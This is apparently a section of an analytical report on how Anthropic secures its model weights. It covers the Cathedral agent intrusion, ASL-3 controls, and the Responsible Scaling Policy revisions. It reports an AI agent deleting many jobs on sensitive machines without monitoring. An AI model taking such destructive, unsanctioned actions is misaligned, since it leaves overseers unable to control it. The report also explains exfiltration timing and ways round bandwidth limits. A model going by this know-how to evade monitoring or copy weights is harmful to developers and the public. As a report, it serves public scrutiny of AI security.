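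According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after the release of its weights. This is weak evidence of safety, because a month is short and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. But it means Clinton's forecast has been confirmed, at most, for what open models can do, not for the harm they cause.

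Clinton told the summit that AI could eventually create a "permanent defender advantage", because software companies will use it to find and fix flaws before they ship a product. This seems plausible for new software from careful companies, but people who depend on old software, or on a supplier that checks its products badly, would get less protection.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic had this problem with its own suppliers. On October 26, 2026, when Vitaly Gudanets was CISO, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded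 cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral months earlier.

The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. The intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the agents never reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's responses.

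Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral tested under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules, did not disclose all its testing and overstated the risk to national security. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Its report was still a draft when the story broke, and neither side had named the vendors or the vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not settle the dispute.

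Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This is compatible with the claim of 12 hours if Cathedral counted only the route that worked. If Anthropic is right, its own software was the harder target, which is a good sign for the security of its model weights.

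But the intrusion didn't test how well the weights were protected. Neither account indicates that Cathedral tried to reach them, and a researcher who keeps access to a minimum stops sooner than a thief would. Internal messages could help a thief work out who has access to the weights and send those people convincing phishing emails. Salary details could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe. Rand's 2023 list of methods included both compromised credentials and attacks through suppliers.

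Anthropic's monitoring is the detail most relevant to a real theft. The company said it had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and had shut off access the same day. It also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the vulnerabilities. But it may have missed other activity, which a spy would not have reported. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind.

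## How does security limit what Anthropic may train and release?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) barred the company from training or releasing a dangerous model that it could not protect well enough. The current version keeps one firm minimum, the protections known as ASL-3. Anthropic did not design these to stop a foreign state that sets out to steal its model weights. For more dangerous models, the policy relies mostly on public goals, published risk assessments and the judgement of two executives.

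### From test results to restrictions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic first tested what a model could do and compared the results with its capability thresholds. From October 2024, it had to show that a model was well short of a threshold, so an unclear result counted in favour of stronger protections.

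A model that reached a threshold, or might have, needed two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, make a released model harder to misuse, and security makes the weights harder to steal. The safeguards depend on security, because a stolen copy runs without the filters. If the protections fell short, Anthropic had to restrict both deployment and further scaling, so poor security could stop the training of a larger model as well as the release of a finished one.

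The Frontier Red Team supplies much of the evidence about what a model can do, but outsiders contribute too. Anthropic said in March 2025 that tests by the American and British government AI institutes had informed its decision on the safety level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The US National Nuclear Security Administration was running its own tests of Claude's nuclear knowledge in a classified environment because the subject is sensitive. The security organisation then has to meet whatever standard the evidence requires.

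Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what training or release may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The policy gives no veto to the head of the red team or the CISO.

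Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the current officer. If Kaplan still holds the role, the officer understands the models unusually well but also has an interest in seeing them finished.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

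Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4's test results improved, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found the model different in kind from any they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

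Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to prepare the protections early, partly so that it could fix their faults before it needed them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* kept open the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than Anthropic feared. The early start mattered because a company that waits for proof may not have its protections ready when its model is.

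The security half of ASL-3 covered attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It covered state-sponsored hackers only when they used broad techniques not aimed specifically at Anthropic. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. It also excluded about ten other groups with similar resources, which could build new kinds of attack from zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about).

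Anthropic reasoned that the model should not add much to the harm such groups can already do. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons scientists. It is less convincing as an account of what happens after a theft, because the state could pass the weights on or lose them to another thief.

The company introduced more than 100 new security controls. One of them, two-person approval, requires anyone who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to agree. The permission soon expires. These requirements make a thief who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic also blocked unapproved software on employees' computers and required extra review of some changes to sensitive code. Security staff made up 5.2 percent of its employees, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent that the standard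 expected.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are so large that a slow connection makes them take much longer to steal. Anthropic has not published the limits, so the speeds here are only illustrative. If the weights take up one terabyte, the rough size Jason Clinton gave in 2023, and a thief can use the whole connection without interruption, copying them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Defenders could easily miss a theft that takes two hours, but they would have many chances to notice one that takes nine days.

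A thief could shorten that time by storing each number in the weights less precisely, which could halve both the file size and the time, with some loss of quality. Using several connections at once would also shorten it, and carrying the weights out on a storage device would avoid the limit altogether. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

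### The dispute over insiders

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described the change on its policy page as a minor revision to a footnote.

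The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic applies it to any insider, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore had to protect the weights from employees who would need to break in, but not from those who had such access or could request it. Read literally, the exclusion could also extend to staff at the cloud companies that run Claude, though Anthropic requires those companies to have their own protections against insiders.

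Critics said Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published as news of Opus 4 came out, argued more broadly that the company was retreating from its promises.

Anthropic answered in the policy's record of changes that the danger from weapons comes mainly from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely usable jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other threshold tied to ASL-3 concerned AI that can do AI research, where the main danger was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

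This is a fair argument about which danger is more likely, but it understates the harm a single theft could do. A thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall the copies the way it can fix a jailbreak. The timing also makes it hard to know how much the approaching launch influenced the decision.

The practical effect may have been small. Two-person approval still restricted employees with access, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. There is no published evidence that Anthropic would have failed the older standard, but after the change it no longer had to show that it met that standard.

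Rand's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels against which Anthropic's can be compared. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. SL4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies, and SL5 their highest-priority ones. Anthropic's ASL-3 is roughly equivalent to SL3, except that since May 2025 the company has promised less protection against insiders.

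### The 2026 rewrite

Rand's findings also gave Anthropic a reason to change its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's announcement, cites Rand's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and would need help from national-security agencies. A company that had promised such protection before continuing development might have had to stop indefinitely.

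Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It includes security at about SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic recommends that level for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For models that reach the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses. For those that reach the research threshold, it plans ambitious security projects and much closer monitoring of its own staff and systems. A model could therefore reach either threshold with its weights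 less protected than Anthropic recommends for the industry, and the company could keep training.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race with even one competitor that had not contained the risk, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety would be greatest.

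Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is reasonable, since one company's good security does little if a thief can take a similar model from a rival. But every developer can make the same argument, so it could lead all of them to continue.

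In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. His main complaint was that Anthropic both argues that a model is safe and judges whether that argument is good. He gave more weight to the promised reports and goals, and to the need for senior approval of big advances in capability.

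That approval is strictest when Anthropic's main reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. The board and the Trust must then agree explicitly. This is a real check on the two executives, but it only works if they admit they are relying on that argument.

The policy also has no capability threshold for hacking, the ability that led the company to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by the security blogger at rud.is, explains that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, is open only to invited users, while the public can use Fable 5, which has identical weights but broader filters. Neither the invitation requirement nor the filters would restrict someone who stole the weights.

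Anthropic can still choose to do more than its rules require. Version 3.4 allows it to pause in any circumstances. Security was one reason for the pretraining delay in November 2026.

### The security goals

Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as binding. The table lists the security goals as of October 19, 2026, including two that Anthropic had just completed.

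| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | In progress; Anthropic had just added the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines in them |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to check them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models | January 1, 2027 | In progress |
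| Build a small prototype of a working environment under extreme security | September 30, 2026, moved from May 15 | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |

The prototype environment could lead to the strongest limit on outbound data, which is no outside connection at all. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", according to its *Previous goals*. The check on outputs addresses tampering rather than theft, because it would reveal if someone had secretly replaced or altered a model. It had already caught one harmless fault.

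The models that most need protection may arrive before Anthropic is ready to protect them. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends security at about SL4 for such models. But its main security goal is not due until July 2027, and Anthropic can meet that goal without completing the whole list.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

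Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to rud.is, the report still does not claim that the company's model weights are secure against sophisticated insiders or nation-states that use new zero-day attacks. The company said that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, could stop such attackers.

Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. It is also closing off other ways to get unrestricted use of a model, for instance by checking customers more strictly and making it harder to train a copy on Claude's answers. These measures make stealing the weights more attractive.

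Anthropic listed ten controls, including two-person approval, limits on outbound data and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. It withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six. Anthropic had good reason to do so, since the details would help attackers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the limits on outbound data are low enough yet to work.

The policy requires outside review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A similar review of how Anthropic secures its model weights would be valuable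 because the public can see so little of that work.

The August report also revealed a large gap in the protections that Anthropic had announced with Opus 4. From May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used the model without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with it (the second figure is in The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

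In another case, an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started the work, and the company learned of the incident only because of the deletions. A thief who copied files would leave no such obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover some employees and some work on sensitive machines. The central records due in January 2027 should reduce that gap.

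Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be useful, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company had revealed alarming facts it could have kept private. Such disclosure is the best argument for the new system. The new reports at least disclosed the filter failure, which the old promises had not prevented.

Publication helps less when outsiders cannot test the model. The August report covered "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to offer to customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability. Keeping such a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but a thief could still copy its weights from Anthropic's systems.
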